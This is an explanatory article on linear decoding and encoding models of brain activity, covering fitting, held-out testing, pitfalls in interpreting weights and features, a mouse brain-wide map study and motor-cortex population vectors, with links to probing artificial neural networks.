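# Linear decoding and encoding models of brain activity, and what they imply for interpreting artificial neural networks

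## What are linear decoding and encoding models?

Linear decoding and encoding models are statistical models neuroscientists use to relate brain activity to what an animal or person sees, decides or does. A decoding model uses recorded activity to predict something outside it, such as which picture was on the screen or which way an arm moved. An encoding model predicts the activity from a description of the picture or task. Both are linear because each prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Since about 2016, machine-learning researchers have fitted the same kind of model, which they call a probe, to the inner activity of artificial neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots. Neuroscientists have had longer to learn what such models can show and when their results are misleading, but it is an open question how much of that experience applies to artificial networks.

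### What researchers record

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode near a neuron detects its spikes, and researchers use the number of spikes in a short window, such as the first fifth of a second after a picture appears, as the neuron's response. Electrodes can now record many neurons at once. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (where "probe" means the physical electrode), Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels in mice and decoded the animals' movements from more than 20 brain regions. The brain-wide map of the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium, covers 279 brain areas in 139 mice from 12 laboratories, according to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*.

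Human studies mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen levels, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and each voxel's response averages over very many neurons. A typical voxel in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, holds around 40,000 neurons according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* gives a figure of about a million brain cells per voxel.

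An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit typically takes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the resulting number, called its activation. The activations of one layer for one input correspond to the responses of many neurons to one stimulus. Researchers can read every unit's activation exactly, whereas an electrode or a scanner gives only a noisy sample of brain activity.

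In all three cases the result is an activity pattern, a list of numbers with one for each unit, where a unit may be a neuron, a voxel or an artificial unit. With two units, the pattern is a point on a graph, with the first unit's response on one axis and the second's on the other. With a thousand units, it is a point in a space with a thousand axes, which obeys the same geometry. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) calls this space the activity space. If a person sees the same picture many times, the noise varies from one showing to the next, so the patterns form a cloud of points. Different pictures give different clouds, which may overlap.

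### The two models

Let x be the activity pattern on one trial and s the variable of interest. A linear decoder computes

ŝ = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the hat marks a prediction, w holds one weight per unit, and b is a constant. If s is a quantity such as speed, then ŝ is the predicted speed. If s is one of two categories, the researcher can code them as −1 and +1 and go by the sign of ŝ. Geometrically, w is a direction in activity space, and ŝ depends only on how far along that direction the pattern lies. The patterns with ŝ = 0 form a flat boundary at right angles to w, and the decoder assigns the two sides of this boundary to the two categories.

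An encoding model needs a description of the stimulus first. Suppose an experiment has T trials, F features and N units. The table S has a row for each trial and a column for each feature, and the table X has a row for each trial and a column for each unit. The model is

X ≈ SB

where B holds the weights, one for every pairing of a feature with a unit. To fit it, researchers usually choose the B that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty: λ times the sum of the squared weights. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

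B = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹SᵀX

Here Sᵀ is S with rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If λ is zero, there is no penalty, and the weights fit every fluctuation in the data, including noise. Raising λ shrinks the weights towards zero, so the fit depends less on chance variation in a few trials. If λ is too large, the model predicts little more than each unit's average response. The same method fits a decoder if S and X are swapped.

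The word "linear" describes only the last step. In a 2008 study that Naselaris and colleagues take as their main example, Kay and colleagues first converted photographs into the outputs of many Gabor wavelets, filters that respond to stripes of a given position, orientation and width. This conversion is nonlinear, but the next step, fitting a weighted sum of the filter outputs to each voxel's response, is linear. The choice of features is a hypothesis about what the brain area represents, and the linear fit tests it.

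### A small example

Suppose a researcher shows an animal two pictures of dogs and two of cats, and counts the spikes of two neurons.

| Trial | Picture | s | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | −1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | dog | −1 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | cat | +1 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | cat | +1 | 11 | 4 |

The units average 10 and 5 spikes. Subtracting these averages leaves −1, −3, 3, 1 for unit 1 and 1, −1, 1, −1 for unit 2.

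We start with the encoding model, which has s as its only feature. SᵀS is 4, since each trial contributes 1, and SᵀX is 8 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2. Without a penalty, the weights are 8/4 = 2 and 0, so the model predicts 12 spikes from unit 1 for a cat and 8 for a dog, and 5 spikes from unit 2 for either. A penalty of λ = 4 shrinks the first weight to 8/(4 + 4) = 1, which moves the predictions for unit 1 closer together, to 11 and 9.

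Without a penalty, the decoder that best fits the raw counts has w = (0.5, −0.5) and b = −2.5. On trial 1 it gives 4.5 − 3 − 2.5 = −1, a dog, and it is also exactly right on the other three trials. Unit 2 responds equally to cats and dogs, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as unit 1's because the two units fluctuate together. Both fire one spike more than usual on trials 1 and 3 and one spike fewer on trials 2 and 4, so subtracting one count from the other cancels the noise. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) uses a similar two-voxel case to show why decoder weights are a poor guide to where information is.

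### Held-out testing and the noise ceiling

A perfect score on those four trials is only weak evidence that the decoder will work on new ones, because it had three adjustable numbers to fit them. Suppose two new trials are a cat with counts (12, 6) and a dog with counts (9, 3). The decoder gives +0.5 for both, so it labels both as cats. It gets the dog wrong because the two units no longer fluctuated together on that trial.

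A model with many weights can always fit some of the noise in its training data, which is called overfitting. The standard remedy is to score the model only on held-out data, which are trials not used to fit it. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into ten parts, fits the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, repeating until each part has been the test set. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, a study of whether the activity of neurons in untrained monkeys can be used to distinguish words from non-words, uses this scheme. Choosing λ also requires held-out data, separate from the final test data. In brain recordings, measurements close together in time resemble one another, so Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017), in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, advise keeping neighbouring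 moments on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the model is in effect trained on its test data.

When a model predicts categories, its score is usually the percentage it gets correct, compared with chance. For continuous predictions, a common score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average of the test data. On the two new trials, the encoding model without a penalty scores 0.78 for unit 1 and −0.11 for unit 2. A negative score means that guessing the average would have been more accurate.

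An encoding model makes the same prediction every time the same stimulus appears, but the brain's response varies between showings, and no model of the stimulus can predict that variation. The best attainable score is therefore limited, and is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers show some stimuli repeatedly and measure how far the responses agree. One method, which Holdgraf and colleagues describe, splits the repetitions at random into two halves, averages each half, scores one average against the other, and repeats this many times. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, calculate the share of a voxel's variance that is consistent across repetitions. If that share is 0.4, a model with an R² of 0.3 explains three quarters of the variance that any model could explain. The ceiling is itself an estimate that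 depends on assumptions about the noise. Most artificial networks produce the same activations each time they receive the same input, so their noise ceiling is a perfect score.

### Why linear models?

Researchers use linear models partly for practical reasons. Brain data are scarce and noisy, and a typical fMRI dataset has about 100,000 voxels. Holdgraf and colleagues give a rule of thumb of at least ten times as many data points as features for an ordinary least-squares fit, and report that some experiments have fewer data points than weights. Flexible models need even more data. A penalised linear fit also has a single best solution that a computer can find quickly, whereas fitting a nonlinear model can get stuck on a worse one.

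The other part is an argument about neurons. Neurons can combine their inputs nonlinearly, but to a first approximation, a neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, and fires if the total is high enough. A linear decoder with a threshold does the same. So if a linear decoder can extract a variable from a brain area, a single neuron that receives input from enough of that area could too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that researchers sometimes call such information "explicit".

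The argument also explains why researchers are suspicious of more powerful decoders. The retina of someone looking at a photograph contains, in some form, all the visual information that the brain will use to recognise a face. A sufficiently flexible decoder could therefore tell faces from houses using retinal activity alone, but Naselaris and colleagues point out that it would be a mistake to conclude that the retina represents faces. The decoder would be doing processing that the brain does in later stages, and a linear decoder can do much less of it.

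Kragel, Carter and Huettel (2012) counted publications up to August 2011 and found that linear methods were becoming more common relative to nonlinear ones. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) argue that linear models are justified only for some research goals. A clinician who wants to predict Alzheimer's disease from a scan, for example, has no reason to require a linear model. Deep networks have since improved both encoding and decoding, according to *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (2025), but linear models remain the usual choice for predicting voxel responses.

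### From brain scans to probes

Cox and Savoy showed in 2003 that a classifier could tell from fMRI patterns which kind of object a person was looking at, such as a bird, a chair or a teapot. Two years later, Kamitani and Tong decoded the orientation of a visual pattern from V1. This was surprising because each voxel contains neurons that prefer every orientation, so it should respond equally to all of them. Some voxels had a slight bias, which was too weak to be of much use alone, but a weighted sum over many voxels made it possible to decode the orientation. Decoding was soon used throughout fMRI research, and voxel-by-voxel encoding models followed later in the decade.

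The first comparable work on artificial networks came about ten years after Kamitani and Tong. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and other properties of words from the lists of numbers that language software used to represent them. In 2016 several groups did the same with the inner layers of translation systems and of networks that process whole sentences. The general method has hardly changed since. The researcher runs inputs through a trained network without altering it, records the activations h at some layer, and fits a small supervised model, called the probe, to predict a known property z from h. Unless stated otherwise, "probe" here means a linear decoder.

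The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Each probe computes Wh + b, which is one linear decoder per category, and converts the results into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error was 94 percent after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers and 31 percent after the last, falling at almost every step between. A weighted sum can extract more of the information about the category from later layers, even though they cannot contain more information about the photograph than the earlier layers, whose output is their only input.

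Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, write that probing originated in neuroscience and that several groups later introduced it to artificial networks. Neuroscience did come first, but it is less clear that machine learning researchers got the idea from there. Alain and Bengio started from a puzzle in information theory and surveyed only machine learning as related work. Early language studies used probing to evaluate their systems in finer detail. Some of this looks like reinvention, which would help explain why the two fields later had many of the same arguments.

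Methods, warnings and findings from the study of brains might all carry over to artificial networks. The methods carry over most easily, because the formulas and the rules for held-out testing are the same, and the data are cleaner and far more plentiful. The warnings are about what a successful fit does and does not show, and many of them apply to networks too because they concern the logic of the fit rather than neurons. Ivanova and colleagues report that both communities now agree that decodability alone is often not enough to establish what role a feature plays in a system. The findings are the hardest to carry over. If a brain area holds a variable in a form that a weighted sum can extract, the mathematics doesn't imply that a trained network will do the same. That inference requires a reason to expect that training a network leads to solutions similar to those that evolution and learning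 produce in brains.

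## What does a successful fit show, and what does it leave open?

A linear decoder that beats chance on held-out trials shows that the activity pattern carries information about the variable, in the statistical sense that someone who knew the pattern could guess the variable more accurately than someone who did not. Researchers usually want to claim more, for instance that a brain area represents faces, that particular neurons are responsible, or that behaviour depends on the activity. A good score alone supports none of these claims. Testing whether behaviour depends on the activity requires interventions, which a later section covers. The other gaps come from the fitting method itself, so they affect probes of artificial networks as much as brain recordings.

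### Sensitivity and specificity

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate two properties that the word "represents" tends to blur. Both start from the mutual information I(s; r), which is the amount by which knowing the neural response r reduces uncertainty about the variable s. Sensitivity divides this by H(s), the total uncertainty about the variable. Specificity divides it by H(r), the total variability of the response:

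sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Suppose a stimulus appears on the left or the right equally often (1 bit of uncertainty), and a group of neurons produces 1,024 different patterns equally often (10 bits). If each pattern occurs with only one side, a good enough decoder can always identify the side, and sensitivity is 1/1 = 1. But the side accounts for only one of the ten bits of variation in activity, so specificity is 1/10. The other nine bits could reflect other features of the stimulus, the animal's movements or noise.

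Decoding accuracy approximates how sensitive a brain area's activity is to a feature, and encoding accuracy approximates how specific that activity is to the feature. A feature can therefore be decoded almost perfectly from an area whose activity mostly reflects something else.

Decoding has statistical advantages when the aim is only to detect information, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain. A decoder combines many units and can exploit the noise they share, whereas an encoding model fitted to one unit at a time cannot. Researchers also test decoders on independent data, so a wrong assumption about the noise lowers the score without producing a false discovery.

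A failed fit shows much less than a successful one, because the information may be present in a format the decoder cannot use. Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every step of the calculation depends on the numbers, yet no simple decoder could recover them from the computer's memory.

### New trials, new pictures, new kinds of picture

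How far a decoding result extends depends on what the researcher held out.

| Test data | What success supports |
|---|---|
| New trials with the same stimuli | These particular stimuli produce different patterns |
| New stimuli of the same kind | The patterns distinguish the categories, for stimuli like those in the sample |
| Stimuli of another kind | The distinction rests on something that both kinds of stimulus share |

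Suppose a researcher trains a decoder on responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, then tests it on new responses to the same two photographs. If the decoder succeeds, the patterns contain some information about the stimulus, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that this reveals almost nothing else about the code. The two photographs differ in brightness, colour and outline, so they will produce different patterns in the retina, in V1 and in every later visual area.

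Adding more photographs doesn't help if the researcher trains and tests the decoder on the same ones. If there are more units than photographs, some weighted sum will reproduce almost any division of the photographs into two groups, including a random one. For the same reason, some researchers who probe artificial networks train probes on random labels as a check. To support the claim that an area distinguishes cats from dogs, the researcher must test the decoder on cats and dogs it wasn't trained on. A linear decoder of retinal activity should do badly on that test, because photographs of a black cat and a black dog on a sofa may produce more similar retinal activity than photographs of a black cat on a sofa and a white cat on a lawn.

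A decoder that passes may be relying on the shape of the ears or eyes, or on the lawn, if the dogs in the collection tend to be outdoors. New photographs from the same collection would share that bias, so testing on them wouldn't reveal it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest testing with artificial images that contain only some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If a decoder trained on natural photographs still works on images with only the ears, the brain area probably responds to ears. Other studies train a decoder on one kind of experience, such as seeing a picture, and test it on another, such as imagining the picture.

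Researchers usually fit a separate decoder to each person because fine-grained activity patterns differ between brains. Success on one person's held-out trials suggests that the decoder will work on new stimuli for that person, but showing that it works for other people requires testing it on people whose data weren't used to fit it.

Categories can also be decodable without being separable. If a decoder is right on 70 percent of trials, its errors could come from noise in the measurements or from patterns that overlap in the brain itself, and with brain data it is often impossible to tell which. An artificial network has no measurement noise, so if the best possible linear probe makes errors, no flat boundary fully separates the categories.

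### Decoding from the retina

That a flexible enough decoder could tell faces from houses in the retina follows from a general rule. Let E be the activity at an early stage and L the activity at a later stage that gets all its input from E, so that L = f(E) for some function f. If a decoder g recovers a variable z from L, then a decoder that applies f first and g second recovers z from E equally well. If noise enters on the way from E to L, the early stage is only better off. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

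I(z; E) ≥ I(z; L)

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that an unrestricted probe can decode from an earlier stage anything it can decode from a later one, so we can't use its success to distinguish the stages.

Restricting the decoder to a linear one makes the stages comparable. Suppose a unit fires 2 or 8 spikes for dogs and 5 for cats. Its response determines the category, but a linear decoder cannot separate the two, because any cut-off that puts 5 on one side puts either 2 or 8 there too. If a unit at the next stage responds to the distance from 5, it gives 3 for dogs and 0 for cats, and a cut-off at 1.5 separates them. The second unit has no more information about the category than the first, but the step between them computed the distance from 5, which a linear decoder cannot do. Steps like this are why the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from layer to layer.

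The restriction to linear decoders is therefore part of the finding. For most of the visual system, it is almost uninformative to report that object category is decodable from an area, but reporting that it is linearly decodable there and not in the preceding area describes a change in the format of the information.

A weighted sum may still be a poor model of whatever receives the activity. Ivanova and colleagues note that many computations in dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive input, are nonlinear, as are most steps between layers in language networks. The next stage may therefore easily use a variable that a linear decoder misses. Brain areas also don't form a simple chain. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, about a third of the possible pairs of areas in the primate visual cortex are directly connected. An area may therefore receive information by a route that bypasses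 the supposed earlier stage, and the inequality holds only where the later stage has no other source.

### Which units carry the signal?

It is tempting to treat a decoder's weights as a map of where the information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show how badly this can go wrong, and imagine a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut. Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The signal of interest is s, and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat:

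x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

A decoder with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The two weights are equal in magnitude, even though channel 2 contains no information about s and is useful only for removing the heartbeat from channel 1.

The uninformative channel can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, only channel 1 differs between two experimental conditions, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier then weights channel 2 twice as heavily as channel 1. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, channel 2 alone has 0.04, and the weighted sum has 0.92. Both weights are positive, so checking only for negative weights would not reveal the uninformative channel.

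Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, meaning the weights that extract a signal, from an activation pattern, meaning how strongly the signal appears in each channel. They give a formula for getting from one to the other. For a single decoder with weights w, the activation pattern is

a = Σₓw / σ²

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and σ² is the variance of the decoder's output. In the heartbeat example, let s and d be independent, each with variance 1. Channel 1 then has variance 2, channel 2 has variance 1, and the covariance between them is 1. Multiplying the matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives

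- channel 1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- channel 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The output is s itself, with variance 1, so a = (1, 0). The signal is in channel 1 only, which is correct.

In the small example with two dogs and two cats, the decoder had weights (0.5, −0.5). The same formula turns these into (2, 0), the weights of the encoding model fitted to the same spike counts. They match because the formula converts a linear decoder into the corresponding encoding model. Each entry of Σₓw is the covariance between one unit and the decoder's output.

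The correction maps whatever the decoder extracted, so if the decoder picked up a confound, the result is a map of the confound. A decoder fitted by ordinary least squares helps to detect the signal, but its corrected map is the same, up to scale, as the covariance of each unit with the variable itself, which a researcher could calculate one unit at a time without fitting a decoder.

A small weight can also mislead. When two voxels carry the same signal, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights may arbitrarily set one voxel's weight to zero. How often weights mislead depends on the data. In simulations built on recordings from the surface of the human brain, channels without signal seldom had high weights. Many researchers now apply the correction anyway, since software such as the MNE-Python toolbox includes it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*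 uses it on magnetic recordings of brain activity and keeps only the magnitude of each entry, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices, such as which category counts as positive.

The same problem arises in artificial networks, even though they usually have no noise, because d can be any other feature that varies from input to input. For example, a probe for grammatical number might give weight to units that respond only to sentence length, if subtracting length makes number easier to read. The best direction for reading a feature may then differ from the direction in which activity moves when the feature changes.

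### Which features does the area encode?

Encoding models have a matching weakness. Suppose a model predicts a neuron's response from two features of the object in a picture, its size f₁ and how lifelike it is f₂, and predicts well on new pictures. It is natural to conclude that the neuron encodes size and lifelikeness. But consider two other features, which come from rotating the first pair by 45 degrees:

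g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

g₂ = (f₂ − f₁)/√2

The feature g₁ is high for large living things and g₂ for small living things. Any weighted sum of f₁ and f₂ is also a weighted sum of g₁ and g₂. If the weights on the original features are 3 and 1, the weights on the new ones are 4/√2 and −2/√2. A picture with f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0 has g₁ = √2 and g₂ = −√2. The model with the original features predicts 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, and the model with the new features predicts 4 + 2 = 6.

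The ridge penalty doesn't break the tie, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged: 9 + 1 = 10 for the first model, and 8 + 2 = 10 for the second. Every set of weights on one pair of features therefore has a counterpart on the other pair with the same errors and the same penalty, so the best fits make the same predictions. In matrix form, let Q be any rotation, and replace the feature table S with SQ. The ridge solution B becomes QᵀB, and the predictions are SQQᵀB = SB, as before. The predictions also match on held-out pictures, so testing on more pictures cannot favour either pair.

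Kriegeskorte and Douglas, following Jörn Diedrichsen, use the term "feature fallacy" for treating a model's success as evidence for its particular features. The success supports a claim about the whole set of weighted sums that the features allow and, with a ridge penalty, about which of those sums are more likely. Infinitely many feature sets lead to the same claim. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights would distinguish the two pairs here, since 3 + 1 is less than 4/√2 + 2/√2, but the preference would depend on the researcher's assumption that few weights are large.

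An encoding model can also predict better than chance with the wrong features. In one simulation, the stimuli are the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, and the "brain" represents each number in binary, as 17 ones and zeros that stand in for voxels. The encoding model's only features are the five decimal digits. After a linear fit to 90 percent of the numbers, the model predicts a binary pattern for each of the other 10,000. The test ranks all the candidate patterns by how close they are to the prediction. On average, the correct pattern ranked above about 70 percent of the candidates, where chance is 50 percent.

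By the usual standard, the model succeeds on new stimuli, yet nothing in the simulated brain uses decimal digits. It works because the decimal and binary codes are systematically related. For instance, the first binary digit is 1 only for numbers from 65,536 upwards, so the first decimal digit predicts it well. A real study could go wrong in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a voxel that responds only to faces. A set of semantic descriptors unrelated to faces might still predict its response if together they capture the situations where faces tend to appear.

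The model's score is also a clue that something is wrong. The simulation has no noise, so a correct model would score perfectly, and this one scores far lower. If the features had been letters that each stood for one binary digit, the fit would have been perfect. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend comparing several models by the share of the explainable variance each one accounts for. They liken celebrating a single significant model to treating a significant linear correlation as proof that a relationship is linear.

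Comparisons between feature sets also need care. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a list of every letter in every word will almost certainly predict a language network's activations better than a set of grammatical labels because it is much richer, but it would explain very little.

### Causes and effects

Researchers often describe fitted models in causal language, saying for example that activity in a brain area drives memory or that a rhythm influences attention. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, work out when a fit justifies such statements. They argue that this depends both on whether the model is an encoder or a decoder and on whether the stimulus or response it relates to brain activity comes before or after that activity. A picture comes before the activity it evokes, so an encoding model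 that predicts activity from pictures runs from cause to effect, and a decoder runs from effect to cause. For a button press, which comes after the activity, these directions are reversed.

They call a unit relevant to the encoding model if its activity depends statistically on the stimulus or response. It is relevant to the decoder if removing it would make the best possible decoder worse, given all the other units. This is what follows in each case:

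| Experiment | Relevant to the encoding model | Irrelevant to the encoding model | Relevant or irrelevant to the decoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus, then activity | An effect of the stimulus | Not an effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Activity, then response | Inconclusive | Not a cause of the response | Inconclusive |

Only an encoding model in a stimulus experiment supports a firm positive conclusion about cause and effect, because the researcher chooses the stimulus at random and so nothing else can be causing both the stimulus and the activity. Researchers can't randomise an animal's responses, so if a neuron's activity predicts a button press, the activity may cause the press, or an unrecorded area may cause both.

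Decoders show little on their own, but they become more useful in combination with encoding models. In the heartbeat example, channel 2 is irrelevant to the encoding model and relevant to the decoder. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a channel provides "brain state context". It shares a source of variation with a channel that the stimulus affects, but the stimulus does not affect it. If a unit is relevant to the encoding model and irrelevant to the decoder, the stimulus affects it only indirectly, through other recorded units.

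They tried this on scalp recordings from 18 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The results suggested that the instruction acted directly on rhythms of 8 to 14 cycles per second over sensorimotor or visual areas, and only indirectly on rhythms in some higher areas. "Directly" is relative to what they measured, since an unrecorded area could lie in between. The rules also assume that the statistical tests detect every dependency, which no finite dataset can guarantee.

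The stimulus rule transfers well to artificial networks, where a researcher can choose any input and record every unit. An encoding model can then show which units an input feature affects, but not whether those units affect the output.

### A map of the mouse brain

People most often misread a good score when the variable they are studying is correlated with another. Pohl and colleagues use the example of an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If the red apples are mostly ripe and the green ones mostly not, a decoder will be able to predict ripeness from a response to colour. The remedy is to use apples that can be green when ripe, and to test whether the response still predicts ripeness among apples of one colour.

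*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports the International Brain Laboratory's recordings from 139 mice with 699 Neuropixels probes. The recordings contain 621,733 units, many of which mix the spikes of several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these, from 201 brain regions.

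In the task, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong turn led to a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The patch varied in contrast and was sometimes invisible. For blocks of 20 to 100 trials, it appeared on the same side 80 percent of the time, and the mice learned to take advantage of this. They chose correctly on 81 percent of trials overall, and on 59 percent of those with no visible patch.

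The side of the patch, the mouse's choice and the current block were therefore strongly correlated. If a region perfectly encoded the upcoming choice but did not encode the patch, a decoder could still identify the side of the patch on about 80% of trials.

Angelaki and colleagues analysed each region in several ways. A linear decoder predicted the variable from the neurons recorded together in one session, and the researchers then combined the evidence across sessions. Single-cell tests compared each neuron's spike counts between trials that differed in one variable and matched on the others. A trajectory analysis pooled a region's neurons from all sessions and mice, averaged their activity in steps of 20 milliseconds, and measured how far apart the average patterns moved in activity space for, say, left and right stimuli. It too held the other variables fixed when testing for significance.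 The number of regions, out of 201, in which each method found a significant effect was:

| Variable | Decoding | Single-cell tests | Trajectory analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the stimulus | 40 | 19 | 104 |
| Choice | 172 | 120 | 115 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 | 200 |

The stimulus results cover the first 100 milliseconds after the patch appeared, and the choice results cover the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. The researchers also fitted encoding models to single neurons, but reported only effect sizes because they had no convenient way to test those models for significance.

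The counts of 40, 19 and 104 regions differ partly because the analyses did not all control for the same variables. The decoder did not account for choice or block, and Angelaki and colleagues warn that some of its 40 regions may encode those variables instead of the stimulus. The single-cell tests controlled for both and found fewer regions. But they were also less powerful, because they examined noisy neurons one at a time and could miss a weak signal spread over many. Only 0.5 percent of all neurons passed the test for the side of the stimulus, and even in visual cortex no more than about 10 percent did.

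Weaker controls cannot explain the 104 regions, though, because the trajectory analysis had stricter controls than the decoder and still found more than twice as many. It probably found more because it pooled neurons across sessions, which averages away much of the noise. Pooling also means that the analysis cannot show whether an effect recurs from session to session. The decoder's count may therefore include some regions because of confounds and miss others because it used only one session's neurons at a time.

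For choice, the pattern is closer to what confounding would produce, because decoding found the most regions and both methods with controls found fewer. Some of the 172 regions decoding found may have been included only because they respond to the patch or the block. But the claim that choice signals are widespread doesn't depend on the decoder. With the controls, well over 100 regions still showed choice signals, including many in the midbrain and hindbrain, and 4 percent of all neurons passed the single-cell test.

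The most striking case is feedback, where decoders distinguished reward from error in nearly every region, often almost perfectly. However, mice lick when they are rewarded, and much of the activity rose and fell about ten times a second, closely related to the licking. Angelaki and colleagues think movement probably mattered more than the reward itself. Holding the other task variables fixed does not separate the two effects, because reward and licking always occurred together in this experiment.

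The same data show that sensitivity and specificity can differ widely. Reward was decodable almost everywhere and contributed more to the activity of single neurons than any other task event in the encoding model, but it raised R² by an average of only 0.0086, less than one percent of the variance. Single-trial spike counts are noisy, so no model would explain nearly all of the variance, but Angelaki and colleagues conclude that the task does not drive most of the brain's activity.

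The researchers also had to work out what counted as chance. To test whether a region's activity carried information about wheel speed, they also measured how well it predicted wheel movements from other sessions, including those of other mice. These predictions were often better than expected from unrelated data, because mice speed up and slow down in much the same way on every trial. The uncorrected scores were therefore too high, but after correcting for this, they could still decode wheel speed from 163 regions.

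Angelaki and colleagues also caution that failing to find a variable in a region is not evidence that the region lacks it. The stimulus results support this, since decoding found no significant trace of the stimulus side in 161 regions, but the trajectory analysis found one in at least 64 of them.

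## What can be decoded linearly from the brain?

The recordings from across the mouse brain yielded weak signals in many places, whereas the classic successes of linear decoding used stronger signals from fewer areas. Most of these successes came from the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects.

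### The population vector

In the first experiments on arm movements, which *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes, a rhesus monkey moved a handle from the centre of a table to one of eight lights arranged in a circle. About 75 percent of the motor cortex cells that were active during movement changed their firing rate smoothly with its direction. Each of these cells fired fastest for one preferred direction and more slowly the further the movement turned away from it. A cosine describes this well:

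r = b + k cos(θ − φ)

Here r is the firing rate, θ the direction of movement, φ the cell's preferred direction, b its baseline rate and k the strength of its tuning. One cell's firing rate is not enough to determine the direction, because the rate is the same for movements 60 degrees to the left and 60 degrees to the right of the preferred direction.

Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, resolved the ambiguity by letting many cells vote. Their method has three steps:

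1. Estimate each cell's preferred direction from its firing rates during movements in several directions. This is an encoding model, with direction as the stimulus.
2. For the movement to be decoded, draw an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the cell's rate minus its baseline. If the difference is negative, the arrow points the opposite way.
3. Add the arrows. Their sum is the population vector, and its direction is the prediction.

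Suppose four cells prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each has b = 20 and k = 10. For a movement at 30 degrees, they fire at about 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15 spikes per second, which is 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5 relative to baseline. The cells that prefer 0 and 180 degrees together contribute 17.3 towards 0 degrees, because the negative value reverses the 180-degree cell's arrow. The other two together contribute 10 towards 90 degrees. The sum points at 30 degrees, the direction of the movement.

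Each coordinate of the population vector is a weighted sum of firing rates, so the population vector is a linear decoder. Its weights come straight from the encoding model and are not fitted to make its predictions accurate. Georgopoulos and colleagues proved that it is exact if tuning is symmetric around the preferred direction, preferred directions are spread evenly, and b and k are unrelated to preferred direction. It can be wrong when these conditions fail. For example, if two more cells that prefer 0 degrees join the four, the sum shifts to 16 degrees because that direction is now over-represented. A least-squares decoder would correct for the imbalance.

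Their recordings came close to meeting these conditions. They recorded 475 tuned cells in the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys as the monkeys reached from a central point to eight targets in three-dimensional space. The population vector missed the direction of the reach by 14.6 degrees on average, where a random guess would miss by 90. Its direction became steadier as they added cells, up to about 150, and adding more made little difference. In one example, the vector pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the arm moved.

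The test was easy by later standards, because the researchers averaged firing rates over five to eight repetitions and used the same eight movements to estimate the preferred directions and to test the prediction. The result also depended on how they scaled each cell's contribution. They tried 12 schemes, with average errors from 9.8 to 34.9 degrees, and the two that didn't normalise the firing rates did worst.

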